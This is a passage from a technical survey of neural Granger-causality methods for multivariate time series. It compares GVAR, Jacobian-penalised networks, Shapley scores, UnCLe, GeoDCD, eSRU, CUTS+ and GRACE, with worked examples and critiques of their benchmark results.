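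One design scored 0.07 on a set of molecules, against 0.16 for random parts. On a synthetic dataset that it classified perfectly, it scored 0.50, worse than the 0.42 for random parts. Another design had a perfect score of 0.00 on a second set of molecules, but so did the random parts. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be faithful to the networks' internal concepts but lose accuracy when the network translates them back into nodes and edges. GVAR doesn't need that translation, but comparing its coefficients with chance would be just as useful. Marcinkevičs and Vogt graded GVAR on edges and signs, which doesn't directly test whether the coefficients are faithful to the model.

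The contributions in NAVAR, the additive model, are harder to redistribute among series than GVAR's, because each function takes only one series as input. The model can still shift contributions between closely related series, however. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Beyond Coefficients*, tested more directly whether a high score means that the forecast depends on the edge. They trained NAVAR on the same democracy indicators as in their study of response curves, using the years up to 2019. For 2020 to 2024, they removed one source's contribution at a time and compared the forecast errors using a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between two sets of errors could be due to chance.

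In forecasts of suffrage, the indicator "equal access" scored 0.0065 and "equal protection" scored 0.0056. Removing "equal access" made no significant difference (p = 0.15), but removing "equal protection" did (p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸). Kuskova and colleagues conclude that the size of a score does not show whether an edge is necessary.

The example is weaker than the p-values suggest. The two scores are close, and removing the "necessary" edge raised the error by only 0.002% or 0.003%, depending on which published figures one uses. With 139 countries, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant if it is consistent. The model was also not retrained after an edge was removed, which the paper lists as a limitation, so the test can make an edge look more necessary than it is.

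### The case against marginal attribution

Many explanation methods can be applied to any trained forecaster. They score each past value, often by measuring how the forecast changes when that value alone changes or becomes known. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that such scores cannot be combined into a correct description of what a time series model has learned. It requires that two models get the same scores if they agree on all inputs that can actually occur, and that an input score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known.

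Autocorrelation is a problem for the second condition. Suppose a series has two successive values, x₁ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ + noise, both with mean zero. One model's forecast is x₂, and another's is x₂ − x₁. Given only x₁, the expected forecast is 0.5x₁ for the first model and −0.5x₁ for the second. A score based on the size of this shift from zero is the same for both models, although the first never uses x₁.

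For the first condition, suppose that x₂ is exactly 0.5x₁. The forecasts x₂ and 2x₂ − 0.5x₁ are then always equal, but their slopes with respect to x₁ are 0 and −0.5, so any method based on slopes treats them as different. Kuskova and colleagues warn of a related problem with their response curves for NAVAR, where holding a series constant can create input combinations that never occurred in training.

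The preprint's experiments support the second argument better than the first. All eight standard methods in its tests wrongly gave x₁ a non-zero score when x₂ was an exact multiple of x₁. In the autocorrelation test, six of the eight correctly gave x₁ a score of zero for the model that ignores it. These included KernelSHAP, a popular version of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging the effect of revealing each one.

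This conflicts with the preprint's own theorem, whose proof covers two variants of SHAP. The argument works for the variant that fills in unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones. The other variant ignores the known inputs when it fills in the rest, and it gives x₁ a score of zero for a linear model that doesn't use x₁.

The grading is also uneven. A score of 0.01 counts as an error for one method, where the correct score is zero, and as a successful detection for another, where the correct score is not zero. Three other methods replace a removed value with one that is plausible given the rest of the series. They avoided both kinds of false edge, but two of them gave x₁ a score of zero when the model used it.

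GVAR fits its coefficients with all the series present, so they are not marginal scores. The preprint recommends replacing flat scores with an array that has one entry for every source, target and lag, and GVAR produces such an array at every time step. Positive and negative entries can cancel when the preprint averages them over the data, but GVAR's score avoids this problem.

But according to the preprint, the shape of the array is not enough, and the preprint does not settle how to construct entries that meet both conditions. GVAR's coefficients violate the first condition in a more basic way than slopes do. Two GVAR models can give the same output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur, and still have different coefficients, as the splits of x₁x₂ show. A differentiable function has only one set of slopes, though they can mislead in regions without data.

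## One shared network, read through its derivatives or responses

Tank and colleagues trained a separate network for each series because the weights of a shared network can be misleading. Its forecasts do not have this problem. In the earlier example, the hidden units were h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the forecast of the first series was ½h₁ + ½h₂. Raising b by 1 raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1, so the forecast does not change. Its derivative with respect to b is ½ − ½ = 0, which is correct even though all eight weights are non-zero.

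An analyst can therefore train one forecaster for all p series and compute its input-output Jacobian, the derivatives of every forecast with respect to every past value:

$$J^{(k)}_{ij}(t) = \frac{\partial \hat{x}_{ti}}{\partial x_{t-k,j}}.$$

With p = 100 and K = 5, there are 100 × 500 = 50,000 derivatives at each time point. Changing the past of series j never changes the fitted model's forecast of series i if and only if the derivatives of that forecast with respect to j's past are zero at every lag and every possible input. Zero input weights are sufficient for this non-causality but not necessary. The derivatives also include the second term of the slope formula, which GVAR's coefficients leave out.

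Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, used the Jacobian to measure variable importance and added a procedure for choosing a threshold. The next step was to make the Jacobian part of the training objective.

### Penalising the Jacobian during training

*Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* introduced this method in 2024 as JRNGC. A single residual MLP takes all pK past values as input and has p outputs, one per series. A residual MLP is a feed-forward network in which each block adds its output to its input, which keeps deep versions easy to train. Because the network takes all lags together, it can represent the products of values at different lags that GVAR misses.

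The training objective is the squared forecast error plus λ times one of two penalties, averaged over time:

$$
\|J\|_1 = \sum_{i,j,k} \big|J^{(k)}_{ij}\big|
\qquad \text{or} \qquad
\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j,k} \big(J^{(k)}_{ij}\big)^2 .
$$

The second is the squared Frobenius norm. Both close the rescaling loophole of the cMLP, because rescaling the layers does not change the derivatives.

The L1 penalty can set small derivatives to exactly zero, while the squared penalty only shrinks them. Suppose the data alone would give a slope of a, and moving the slope to J adds (J − a)² to the error. With the squared penalty, the best J is a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero. With the L1 penalty, the size of the best J is |a| − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ = 0.5, the squared penalty shrinks a real slope of 1 to 0.667 and an accidental slope of 0.1 to 0.067, so the accidental slope is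 still a tenth of the real one. The L1 penalty shrinks them to 0.75 and 0.

The squared penalty does worse when series are correlated. If two series are nearly identical and the forecast needs a total slope of 1, the penalty is 1 when one series has the whole slope, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when they share it equally. The squared penalty therefore tends to produce two edges where there is one. It can also spread an effect at one lag over the neighbouring lags, because successive values of a slowly changing series are nearly identical.

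The squared penalty is attractive because estimating it takes little compute. Automatic differentiation works backwards from an output and returns one row of the Jacobian per pass, so the full matrix takes p passes. A random projection can estimate the squared Frobenius norm in one pass. The method draws a vector v with one entry per output, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes the derivatives of the single number $v^\top \hat{x}_t$. The squared length of the result equals the squared Frobenius norm on average, because the cross terms between different rows cancel.

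For example, a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a squared norm of 3. With v = (1, 1), the projection is (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. With v = (1, −1), it is (0, −1), whose squared length is 1. The average is 3, but a single draw can be far off. The trick depends on squares and does not work for absolute values, so an exact L1 penalty still requires the whole matrix. *Gradient Regularization-based Neural Granger Causality* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the L1 form in its single-forecaster method.

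After training, the score for j → i at lag k is the average size of $J^{(k)}_{ij}$ over time. These scores form a lag-resolved graph, and taking the largest score across lags for each pair gives a summary graph. In practice, neither penalty produces exact zeros. The derivatives depend on many weights and are not themselves parameters, so a proximal step cannot set them to zero, and gradient training leaves even the unneeded derivatives slightly off zero.

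*Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that a joint model trained only to forecast, with no penalty, may learn some of the Granger structure, which then has to be extracted. It also examines how dropout on the input layer, which randomly blanks out inputs during training, affects what the model learns.

### What an average of derivatives can miss

Effects of opposite sign can cancel when signed derivatives are averaged, as they do in the product ab. JRNGC avoids this by taking absolute values first, as GVAR's score does, but this discards the sign of the effect.

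Averaging derivatives over the data misses any dependence that appears only in states the data never reach. Suppose a river responds to temperature only above 30 °C, when a glacier melts quickly, but the recordings stop at 25 °C. The derivative is then zero at every observation. The network's derivatives can also suggest a dependence that doesn't exist, because they are arbitrary outside the recorded range and small errors in the fit can distort them inside it.

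A large derivative doesn't always mean a large effect, either. The function sin(50z)/50 has an average absolute slope of about 0.64 over a wide range of z, but it never adds or subtracts more than 0.02 from the forecast. A noisy fit contains small ripples like this.

*Information-Geometric Neural Granger Causality*, a 2025 conference paper, nonetheless gives a theoretical reason to use derivatives. It interprets existing neural methods as approximations of a measure based on Fisher information, which describes how sharply an outcome's distribution shifts when an input changes. The match is exact under Gaussian assumptions. For a Gaussian outcome with noise variance σ², the Fisher information about an input is J²/σ², where J is the derivative of the outcome's mean with respect to that input. The same derivative therefore gives more Fisher information when the series has less noise.

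### The Shapley-regularised score

*Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality*, from ICML 2026, treats the search for edges as a problem of dividing credit among inputs. The Shapley value comes from game theory and pays each player its average contribution over all the orders in which players could join a team. Computing it usually means summing over an enormous number of teams, but the particular game chosen here has a short solution. Roudane implemented the method independently, and Roudane's *shapneurgc* (2026) gives the resulting score, called Info-Shap, as

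$$\varphi_{ij} = E\big[J_{ij}^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{m \neq j} E\big[\,|J_{ij} J_{im}|\,\big],$$

where j and m run over all past values. The method takes any differentiable forecaster, adds this quantity to the training loss, and uses it again afterwards to score the edges.

The score is zero exactly when series j is Granger non-causal for i, but the average absolute derivative has the same property, so this theorem does not distinguish them. The two differ in the score's second term, which the method's description calls the interaction. This term multiplies two first derivatives, so it can be positive even when the inputs do not interact. For the forecast a + b, both slopes are 1 and each input scores 1 + ½ = 1.5, so the interaction term contributes a third of the score. In Roudane's demonstration on a linear VAR with eight series, the interaction term makes up 79.8% of the total score,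 although no two series in that system interact.

The term does change the ranking, because it raises the scores of edges into series with many parents. For example, a parent with a slope of 1 scores 1 if it is the target's only parent and 2 if the target has two other parents with the same slope.

Summing the score over all inputs of one target shows what the penalty does in training:

$$\sum_j \varphi_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} E\Big[\sum_j J_{ij}^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2} E\Big[\Big(\sum_j |J_{ij}|\Big)^2\Big].$$

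This is half the squared penalty plus half the square of an L1 penalty. The L1 part can push small derivatives to zero, so the method should behave much like an L1-penalised JRNGC. Roudane's tests agree. They used three Lorenz-96 data sets for each value of F, with 20 series and 1,000 observations:

| AUROC | F = 10 | F = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley penalty, exact | 0.722 | 0.988 |
| Jacobian L1, exact | 0.719 | 0.981 |
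| Jacobian squared, random projections | 0.671 | 0.748 |
| Shapley penalty, random projections | 0.670 | 0.744 |

Roudane notes that the Shapley score leads in both columns, but its lead at F = 40 is 0.007, less than the variation in scores between data sets. The gap between the exact L1 penalty and the squared one is more than 30 times that lead, and it combines the effects of the penalty's shape and the projections' noise. On ten monthly US economic series, the Shapley and L1 Jacobian scores ranked the edges very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.937.

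F = 10 is usually the easy setting, but here it is the hard one. These simulations used a time step of 0.01 and added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. At F = 10, a neighbour's influence over such a short step is probably much smaller than the noise.

The official code, MerlynYang's *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality (SRNGC)*, runs the method on a VAR with three lags, Lorenz-96, DREAM3, DREAM4 and CausalTime. According to Roudane, three of the four notebooks that collect its results choose settings by test score, so their results are an upper limit.

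### UnCLe: shuffle one series and measure the damage

Another way to measure a response, without derivatives, is to corrupt an input and see how the error changes. *UnCLe* (Bi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared model designed for this. A shared encoder turns each series' history into several channels of features. In each channel c, a p × p dependency matrix mixes the features of all series to forecast the next step, and a shared decoder turns the forecast features back into values. An L1 penalty keeps the matrices sparse.

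The model takes in the series alone and can produce two kinds of graph. The quick one combines the entries of the dependency matrices across channels. For the other, Bi and colleagues shuffle the values of series j in time, run the trained model again, and record for each target i and time t

$$\Delta_{ij}(t) = \max\big(0,\; \text{error with } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{original error}\big).$$

UnCLe gives a score for every pair of series at every moment, and averaging the scores over time gives a summary graph. The leave-one-out LSTM of Tank and colleagues, which did no better than guessing, compared two separately trained networks. UnCLe compares two runs of the same network, which removes differences due to training.

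Because the error depends on the observed target, UnCLe can detect a changing link even if the fitted model never changes. Suppose x depends on the last value of y with a true coefficient a, and the model has learned a fixed coefficient c. If y has mean zero and variance V, shuffling y raises the expected squared error by 2acV. With c = 0.5, the error rises by 0.8V when a = 0.8 and by 0.2V when a = 0.2, while the model's derivative stays at 0.5.

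Bi and colleagues tested a system of this kind, in which two series influenced each other and the stronger direction reversed every 400 steps. UnCLe's scores reversed shortly after each switch, while GVAR's never did. GVAR's coefficients depend on the last few observed values, which give little indication of which direction is currently stronger.

The formula also has two weaknesses. If an effect reverses its sign while c stays the same, 2acV is negative, and shuffling improves the forecast on average. The cut-off at zero then discards most of the evidence, so a strong effect gets a low score. If there is currently no effect, the average gain is zero before the cut-off but positive after it.

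A harder test had eight series, with lags up to 16 and two pairs whose causal direction reversed every 500 steps. UnCLe's AUROC was 0.921, against 0.723 for GVAR and 0.905 for the best fixed graph. But the best fixed graph had a much higher AUPRC than UnCLe, 0.799 against 0.633. VARLiNGAM, a linear method that outputs one fixed graph, came close to UnCLe on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.902 and an AUPRC of 0.614.

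On motion capture of a forward jump, Bi and colleagues found that UnCLe's graphs fitted the crouch, flight and landing better than those of GVAR and JRNGC. They also checked the graphs against the skeleton and write that UnCLe preserved its connections best, but they report that UnCLe missed 62.0% of the connections between adjacent joints, compared with 60.0% for JRNGC.

### GeoDCD: derivatives that vary with the state

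*Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for largescale spatiotemporal systems* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) returns to derivatives for systems with thousands of series. Its model, GeoDCD, takes the series and a position for each one, such as a sensor's latitude and longitude. It groups nearby series into patches and adjusts the groups during training. A Transformer, a network that weighs past time steps against each other, processes the recent history, and four shared matrices describe how the series influence one another. An L1 penalty applies to the learned links, not to the Jacobian.

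After training, GeoDCD computes the size of the derivative of each forecast with respect to each source, separately for every time window. This gives one graph per window, and averaging these graphs gives a fixed graph. The published formula differentiates only with respect to the source's latest value, so the graphs do not show delays.

On Lorenz-96 with 128 series, GeoDCD reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99. Its graph was 9.6 edits away from the true one on average, against 15.2 for Causalformer, the strongest of ten other methods. GVAR is non-linear, but Yan and colleagues describe it as linear, so its F1 of 0.42 does not support their conclusion that linear methods fail here. The comparison left out JRNGC, the obvious derivative method to compare against.

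Site positions are very informative about the graph in this test, because every true link in Lorenz-96 joins sites at most two places apart on the ring. Linking each site to the two nearest sites on each side, without using the data, would find every true edge and add one false edge per site, giving an F1 of 0.86 and a graph 128 edits from the truth. GeoDCD does much better, so it learns the direction and pattern of the links from the series. But when Yan and colleagues replaced the position-based groups with fixed ones, F1 fell to 0.77 and the graph was 202 edits from the truth.

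GeoDCD also came first on a simulated finance data set of 25 series with random positions, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.72 for Causalformer. This result is the better evidence that the method does not need geography.

Its largest application covers sea-level air pressure on a global grid of 10,512 points. The strongest source of influence was in the southern Indian Ocean, near 45°S, 72°E, and the tropical Pacific had more influence in El Niño winters than in La Niña winters. Nobody knows the true graph for the atmosphere, so Yan and colleagues could only compare these patterns with established climate science, and the patterns were consistent with it. They describe the edges as sensitivities of a fitted model, not the effects of interventions.

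### Gains and losses against separate networks

A shared model needs one training run instead of one for each of the p series, and what it learns from one series can improve its forecasts of related ones. When Bi and colleagues gave every series its own encoder and decoder in UnCLe, performance on a 100-series Lorenz-96 system dropped sharply. Reading causality from derivatives or responses also removes the need to keep each input in its own block of weights, so researchers can use any accurate, differentiable forecaster.

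In return, the researcher gives up the exact zeros that a cMLP gets from proximal updates, and usually has one penalty strength for all targets. It is also easy to train p separate networks on different machines, while the Jacobian becomes slow to compute as p grows. GeoDCD's training time rose roughly in line with the number of series, reaching about 10 hours for 3,834 road sensors, but its full Jacobian takes one backward pass per target in each window.

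Whether sharing finds better edges depends on the design. Bi and colleagues compared the approaches on three Lorenz-96 systems, choosing each method's settings by its score against the true graph. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUPRC:

| | p = 20, F = 10, T = 250 | p = 20, F = 40, T = 250 | p = 100, F = 40, T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLe, shuffling | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.940 / 0.804 | 0.922 / 0.636 |
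| UnCLe, matrices | 0.994 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.531 | 0.865 / 0.356 |
| cMLP | 0.994 / 0.975 | 0.885 / 0.370 | 0.814 / 0.465 |
| JRNGC | 0.983 / 0.714 | 0.807 / 0.266 | 0.612 / 0.018 |

JRNGC does worse than the cMLP in every column, and the gap is largest with 100 series, where a shared network should help most. The search for JRNGC's settings covered only four penalty strengths at a fixed depth and width, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

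The AUPRC figures need some caution. JRNGC's last pair of scores cannot be right as printed, because with 300 true edges among 9,900 candidates, any ranking with an AUROC of 0.612 has an AUPRC of at least 0.034. Bi and colleagues also report an AUPRC of 0.575, against a chance level of about 0.15, for a control in which they shuffled nothing and every edge therefore had the same score. The area under a straight line from a precision of 1 to 0.15 is exactly 0.575, so their calculation probably inflates the AUPRC of methods that give many edges the same score.

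## Many series and few observations

Going from 20 series to 100 raises the number of possible edges from 380 to 9,900. It also multiplies the number of weights in a cMLP or GVAR by about 25, while the length of the recording stays the same.

### Counting the weights

With p = 100 series, K = 5 lags and one layer of 50 hidden units, the cMLP network for one target has 5 × 100 × 50 = 25,000 first-layer weights. The 100 networks, one per target, have 2.5 million first-layer weights in total.

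GVAR has only five networks, one per lag, but each outputs a 100 × 100 matrix of coefficients. Connecting 50 hidden units to 10,000 outputs takes 500,000 weights, so the five networks again need 2.5 million. A single shared network needs 30,000 weights, with 25,000 into its hidden layer and 5,000 out of it.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt call memory a clear disadvantage of GVAR. They say it has many more parameters than the cMLP and similar methods because each of its networks has p² outputs. The count above doesn't support this for the cMLP, since the leading term is p²KH for both models with H hidden units. A second hidden layer would add fewer parameters to GVAR, with 2,500 more weights in each of its five networks compared with 2,500 in each of the cMLP's 100.

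The remark fits recurrent networks better, because their number of input weights does not grow with K. At K = 20, GVAR and the cMLP both need about 10 million weights, while a cLSTM needs about 3 million. GVAR also uses memory for the coefficients it computes, 50,000 per time point or 3.2 million for a batch of 64. The hidden layers of 100 cMLP networks hold only 5,000 numbers per time point.

### Running time

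Marcinkevičs and Vogt timed the methods on a laptop graphics card, training each for 1,000 passes through the data. *Economy Statistical Recurrent Units For Inferring Nonlinear Granger Causality* (Khanna and Tan, 2019) introduced one of these methods, the eSRU, a compact recurrent network designed for short recordings.

| Seconds | 4 series, T = 500, K = 1 | 15 series, T = 200, K = 1 | 20 series, T = 500, K = 5 |
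|---|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.02 | 0.27 | 8.5 |
| cMLP | 20 | 55 | 95 |
| GVAR | 76 | 20 | 198 |
| eSRU | 63 | 258 | 671 |
| cLSTM | 999 | 1,763 | 2,024 |

GVAR was faster than both recurrent networks on the two larger problems, but at 20 series it took twice as long as the cMLP. These times are for single fits. At the last column's rate, fitting a cLSTM at 20 penalty strengths to trace its edges would take about 11 hours. None of these tests had more than 20 series.

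### A linear test with 100 series

*Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* reports weights, times and scores for 100 series. A linear VAR with effects up to lag 5 generated the data, which had at most 600 observations. The models allowed 10 lags, so each target had 1,000 candidate inputs and at most 590 equations. JGC is the earlier Jacobian method of Suryadi and colleagues, and JRNGC is the shared network with a penalty on its derivatives.

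| | Weights | Seconds per epoch | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 11.0 million | 0.22 | 0.940 | 0.851 |
| cLSTM | 15.1 million | 0.43 | 0.845 | 0.606 |
| NAVAR (MLP) | 1.1 million | 0.18 | 0.887 | 0.776 |
| JGC | 5.9 million | 2.33 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| JRNGC, squared penalty | 0.11 million | 0.03 | 0.984 | 0.960 |
| JRNGC, L1 penalty | 0.11 million | 9.80 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The shared network has a hundredth as many weights as the cMLP and is better at finding the edges. But JGC does just as well with 5.9 million weights, so a small model isn't necessary here. JGC and JRNGC both infer edges from derivatives, which probably matters more in this test than their size.

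A small model can still be slow to train. The exact L1 penalty requires computing the whole Jacobian, so an epoch takes about 300 times as long as with the estimated squared penalty. A thousand epochs would take 2.7 hours instead of half a minute.

Removing the penalty lowered the lag-resolved AUPRC of the one-hidden-layer network from 0.950 to 0.667. Adding five residual layers to the penalised network lowered it to 0.688, which is unsurprising because the data were linear. For the same reason, the comparison should have included a lasso VAR.

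The ranking of methods also changes with the data. GVAR reached AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.839 on the two systems with 20 series, but only 0.558 on the 100-series Lorenz-96 system of Bi and colleagues, where its AUPRC was 0.040 against a chance level of 0.03. On that larger system the cMLP scored an AUROC of 0.814, a pairwise linear VAR 0.798 and JRNGC 0.612, so both GVAR and JRNGC did worse than the simplest method there.

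### Accidental edges

Sharing weights saves memory and time but doesn't reduce the number of candidate edges. With 100 series and five lags, each target has 500 candidate inputs, of which perhaps two or three are true Granger causes.

In a recording with 500 time points, the correlation between a target and an unrelated input will typically be about 0.045 in size by chance. Among 500 unrelated inputs, the largest such correlation will be about 0.14. An input whose true effect produces a correlation of 0.1 is therefore likely to rank below at least one unrelated input.

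The largest accidental correlation depends less on the number of candidates than on the length of the recording. It would fall from about 0.14 to about 0.12 with 100 candidates instead of 500, but would double to about 0.28 with 125 time points instead of 500.

### A smaller recurrent unit

The eSRU keeps the component-wise design and the group lasso on input weights, and it reduces the number of weights behind them. It builds on the statistical recurrent unit, or SRU, which has no gates. At each step the SRU computes a few features φ from the current values and some feedback, and it updates running averages of those features at several speeds:

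$$u^{\alpha}_t = (1-\alpha)\,u^{\alpha}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\phi_t .$$

A large α gives an average dominated by recent values, and a small α gives one with a long memory. Combining the two can pick out a stretch of the past. For example, the last three values of a feature, latest first, have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the average with α = 0.5, and 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 in the average with α = 0.1. Subtracting a fifth of the first average from the second leaves weights of 0, 0.04 and 0.056, so the latest value drops out.

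Khanna and Tan made two changes to the SRU so that it uses fewer weights. The feedback in an SRU depends on every running average, which takes 410 parameters with 10 features, four speeds and 10 feedback units. Their eSRU first compresses the averages with a fixed random matrix, which needs no training. If it compresses the 40 averages to five numbers, one feedback layer has 60 parameters. They also added a group penalty on the output weights, which makes each output unit use only a few features and keeps or drops all the speeds of a feature together.

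In their tests on Lorenz-96 with 10 series and 250 observations, the eSRU beat the cMLP, with an AUROC of 0.99 against 0.85 at F = 40 and 0.95 against 0.93 at F = 10. Neither change had much effect on its own. Training the random matrix made no consistent difference, and replacing the group penalty with an ordinary ridge penalty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.04.

The comparison also limited every model to 10 units per layer, which probably hurt the cMLP, since Tank and colleagues had found that wider networks do better. When Marcinkevičs and Vogt gave the cMLP two layers of 50 units, on 20 series with 500 observations, it scored 0.979 at F = 40, while the eSRU scored 0.934. They found that the eSRU's proximal steps set no weights to zero on the simulated fMRI data, so the method ranked the edges but did not produce a graph.

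### Searching in groups

CUTS+ is designed to forecast many series, using one network that passes messages between them. Bi and colleagues describe how it splits the series into groups and filters candidates from coarse to fine. With 100 series in groups of ten, choosing which groups help to forecast each target takes 1,000 decisions instead of 10,000, and only the groups that pass need to be checked series by series. The saving depends on the true edges being rare, and the first stage might miss a weak cause grouped with irrelevant series.

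On the 100-series Lorenz-96 system, CUTS+ had a higher AUROC than the cMLP (0.863 against 0.814) but a lower AUPRC (0.247 against 0.465). It ranked most true edges fairly high but put more false edges at the top than the cMLP did.

CUTS+ scores can be hard to turn into a graph. Fesanghary and Havaldar (2026), in *GRACE*, ran CUTS+ with its published settings and a cutoff of 0.5 on simulated systems of 1,000 observations. The F1 score of CUTS+ fell from 0.510 with 20 series to 0.186 with 50 and 0.055 with 100. With 100 series, it found 91% of the true edges, but only 2.9% of the edges it reported were true. Most of its edge probabilities lay between 0.36 and 0.71, so small errors could push a false edge over the cutoff.

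### Screening with linear tests, then pruning

GRACE, the method Fesanghary and Havaldar propose in the same paper, uses a classical statistical method to discard most candidates before training a neural network. The default screen is CDNOTS, which tests whether a past value of one series still correlates with another series after controlling for a set of other variables. These partial-correlation tests are linear and fast. In the simulations, they rarely discard a true edge but keep many false ones.

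A single network then prunes what is left. Every surviving combination of source, lag and target has its own gate z, and the network forecasts each target from

$$\sum_{c,\ell} z_{c\ell}\,\big(W_{c\ell}\, x_{t-\ell,c} + b_{c\ell}\big),$$

a sum of 64-number vectors that it passes through a small MLP for that target. Each gate depends on a learned number s between 0 and 1 through z = 1.2s − 0.1, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. During training the network adds noise to s, so a gate can land exactly on 0 or 1. The penalty charges each gate for its probability of being open. An open gate costs the same whether its effect is large or small, whereas the lasso charges more for larger coefficients.

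Gates start at about 0.35, and an edge counts as present if its gate ends above 0.5. Fesanghary and Havaldar write that trained gates settle near 0 or 1, but their histograms for 100 series show gates for true edges mostly between 0.55 and 0.85, and gates for false edges at 0 or between 0.25 and 0.40. The two groups still barely overlap at 0.5.

They tested GRACE on simulated systems with lags up to 5 and both linear and non-linear effects. The next table gives precision, recall and F1 for 1,000 observations, averaged over 10 random graphs. TCDF is an older method that reads edges from the attention weights of convolutional networks.

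| | 20 series | 50 series | 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear screen alone | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.95 / 0.53 |
| TCDF | 0.94 / 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.58 / 0.72 |
| GRACE | 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.87 / 0.92 |

With 100 series there are about 60,000 possible combinations of source, lag and target. The published averages imply that about 170 of them are real, that the screen keeps about 435, and that the gates cut these to about 150, of which about four are false. With 300 observations the F1 score was still 0.83.

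The screen is essential. When Fesanghary and Havaldar gave the gated network all the candidates, its F1 score was below 0.02 at both 50 and 100 series. The score also depends on the strength of the gate penalty. At 100 series, it was 0.895 with a fixed strength of 0.01 and 0.485 with 0.05. GRACE sets the strength with a formula fitted to about 1,000 other simulated graphs, and nobody knows how well that formula works on real data.

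A non-linear screen would catch dependencies that partial correlation misses. With 100 series, it raised F1 from 0.922 to 0.944 when there were 2,000 observations, but made no real difference when there were 1,000. A run took almost five hours instead of four minutes.

GRACE assumes that no unobserved series drives two of the recorded ones, that every effect occurs within the maximum lag, and that the effects of different parents are additive. A hidden common cause can create a false edge that improves the forecast, and the gates would then keep it.

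The additivity assumption seems stricter than the model requires, because the MLP comes after the sum and can learn products of the inputs. In a test on Lorenz-96 with 100 series, where the effects multiply, GRACE reached an F1 score of 0.875 with no false edges. The limit is the linear screen, which found only about 78% of the edges, and the gates can't restore an edge that the screen drops. Each series has four parents including itself, and the linear effects of the neighbour i − 1 roughly cancel, so a linear test that missed only that neighbour would find 75% of the edges.

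Fesanghary and Havaldar also tried GRACE on water levels at 12 stations along the Elbe, where each true edge runs from one station to the next downstream. Rain falls on several stations at once and acts as a hidden common cause. The screen found all 11 true edges along with 106 false ones. A single run of GRACE kept all 11 true edges and cut the number of false ones to 69.

The good result came from a variant that ran GRACE on 50 random one-month windows and kept the edges found in more than 70% of them. It recovered 9 of the 11 edges with one false edge, an F1 score of 0.86. The idea is that rain affects only some windows, while the river always flows the same way. But there is no comparison with the screen alone on the same windows, so it is unclear how much the gates contributed. The test also has only 12 series, so it doesn't show how well the method works with many.

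### How much data is enough

Fesanghary and Havaldar work out when one penalty strength can separate true edges from false ones in a linear model with Gaussian noise. Opening the gate of a true edge lowers the average loss by

$$\frac{\beta^2 V}{2\sigma^2},$$

where β is the edge's coefficient, V is the variance of the source that the other parents do not explain, and σ² is the noise variance. Opening a false gate lowers it by only 1/(2T) on average, because it can only fit noise. The ratio of the two is T times the signal-to-noise ratio β²V/σ².

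With β = 0.4, V = σ² = 1 and 1,000 observations, a true edge improves the fit 160 times as much as a typical false one, but with β = 0.05 it improves the fit only 2.5 times as much. To separate the true edges from all the false ones at once, T has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of false candidates, divided by the weakest edge's signal-to-noise ratio. The accidental correlations above grow at the same slow logarithmic rate. The simulations used coefficients between 0.40 and 0.89 in size, so they contained no very weak edges.

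A network can fit more noise through one open gate than a linear model can with one coefficient. Fesanghary and Havaldar suggest dividing the ratio by the number of parameters the network can effectively use, which may be as large as the hidden dimension. With a ratio of 160 and a hidden dimension of 64, this gives 2.5, so an edge that a linear model finds easily could be barely detectable for a network.

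They offer this as intuition, not a guarantee for the full model, and it doesn't transfer directly to the cMLP. If each extra hidden unit required that much more data, wide cMLPs should have done worse on Lorenz-96, but they did better. Penalties and early stopping probably keep the effective number of parameters well below the width.

### DREAM3

The DREAM3 recordings have 966 time points for 100 genes. A cMLP with two lags cannot predict the first two points of each of the 46 runs, which leaves 874 points to fit. Even with five hidden units, the network for one gene has 1,011 parameters.

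In the 2018 version of their paper, Tank and colleagues compared the cMLP and cLSTM with published scores for a lasso VAR, a kernel regression method and a dynamic Bayesian network. The cLSTM had the best AUROC on all five gene networks. The cMLP beat the older methods on two of the yeast networks, tied for best on the third, and was slightly behind the kernel method on both *E. coli* networks. Both neural methods were far ahead by AUPRC. Tank and colleagues thought the cLSTM might have gained from using more of each run, but it trains on 920 points against the cMLP's 874, only 5% more.

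Khanna and Tan then reran the cMLP and cLSTM using the group's own code, with the same layer sizes and number of lags. Later papers, including *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, copied the resulting scores, so the low figures that appear across this literature come from a single rerun.

| AUROC | E. coli 1 | E. coli 2 | Yeast 1 | Yeast 2 | Yeast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP (rerun) | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.585 | 0.506 | 0.528 |
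| cLSTM (rerun) | 0.629 | 0.609 | 0.579 | 0.519 | 0.555 |
| eSRU | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.550 |
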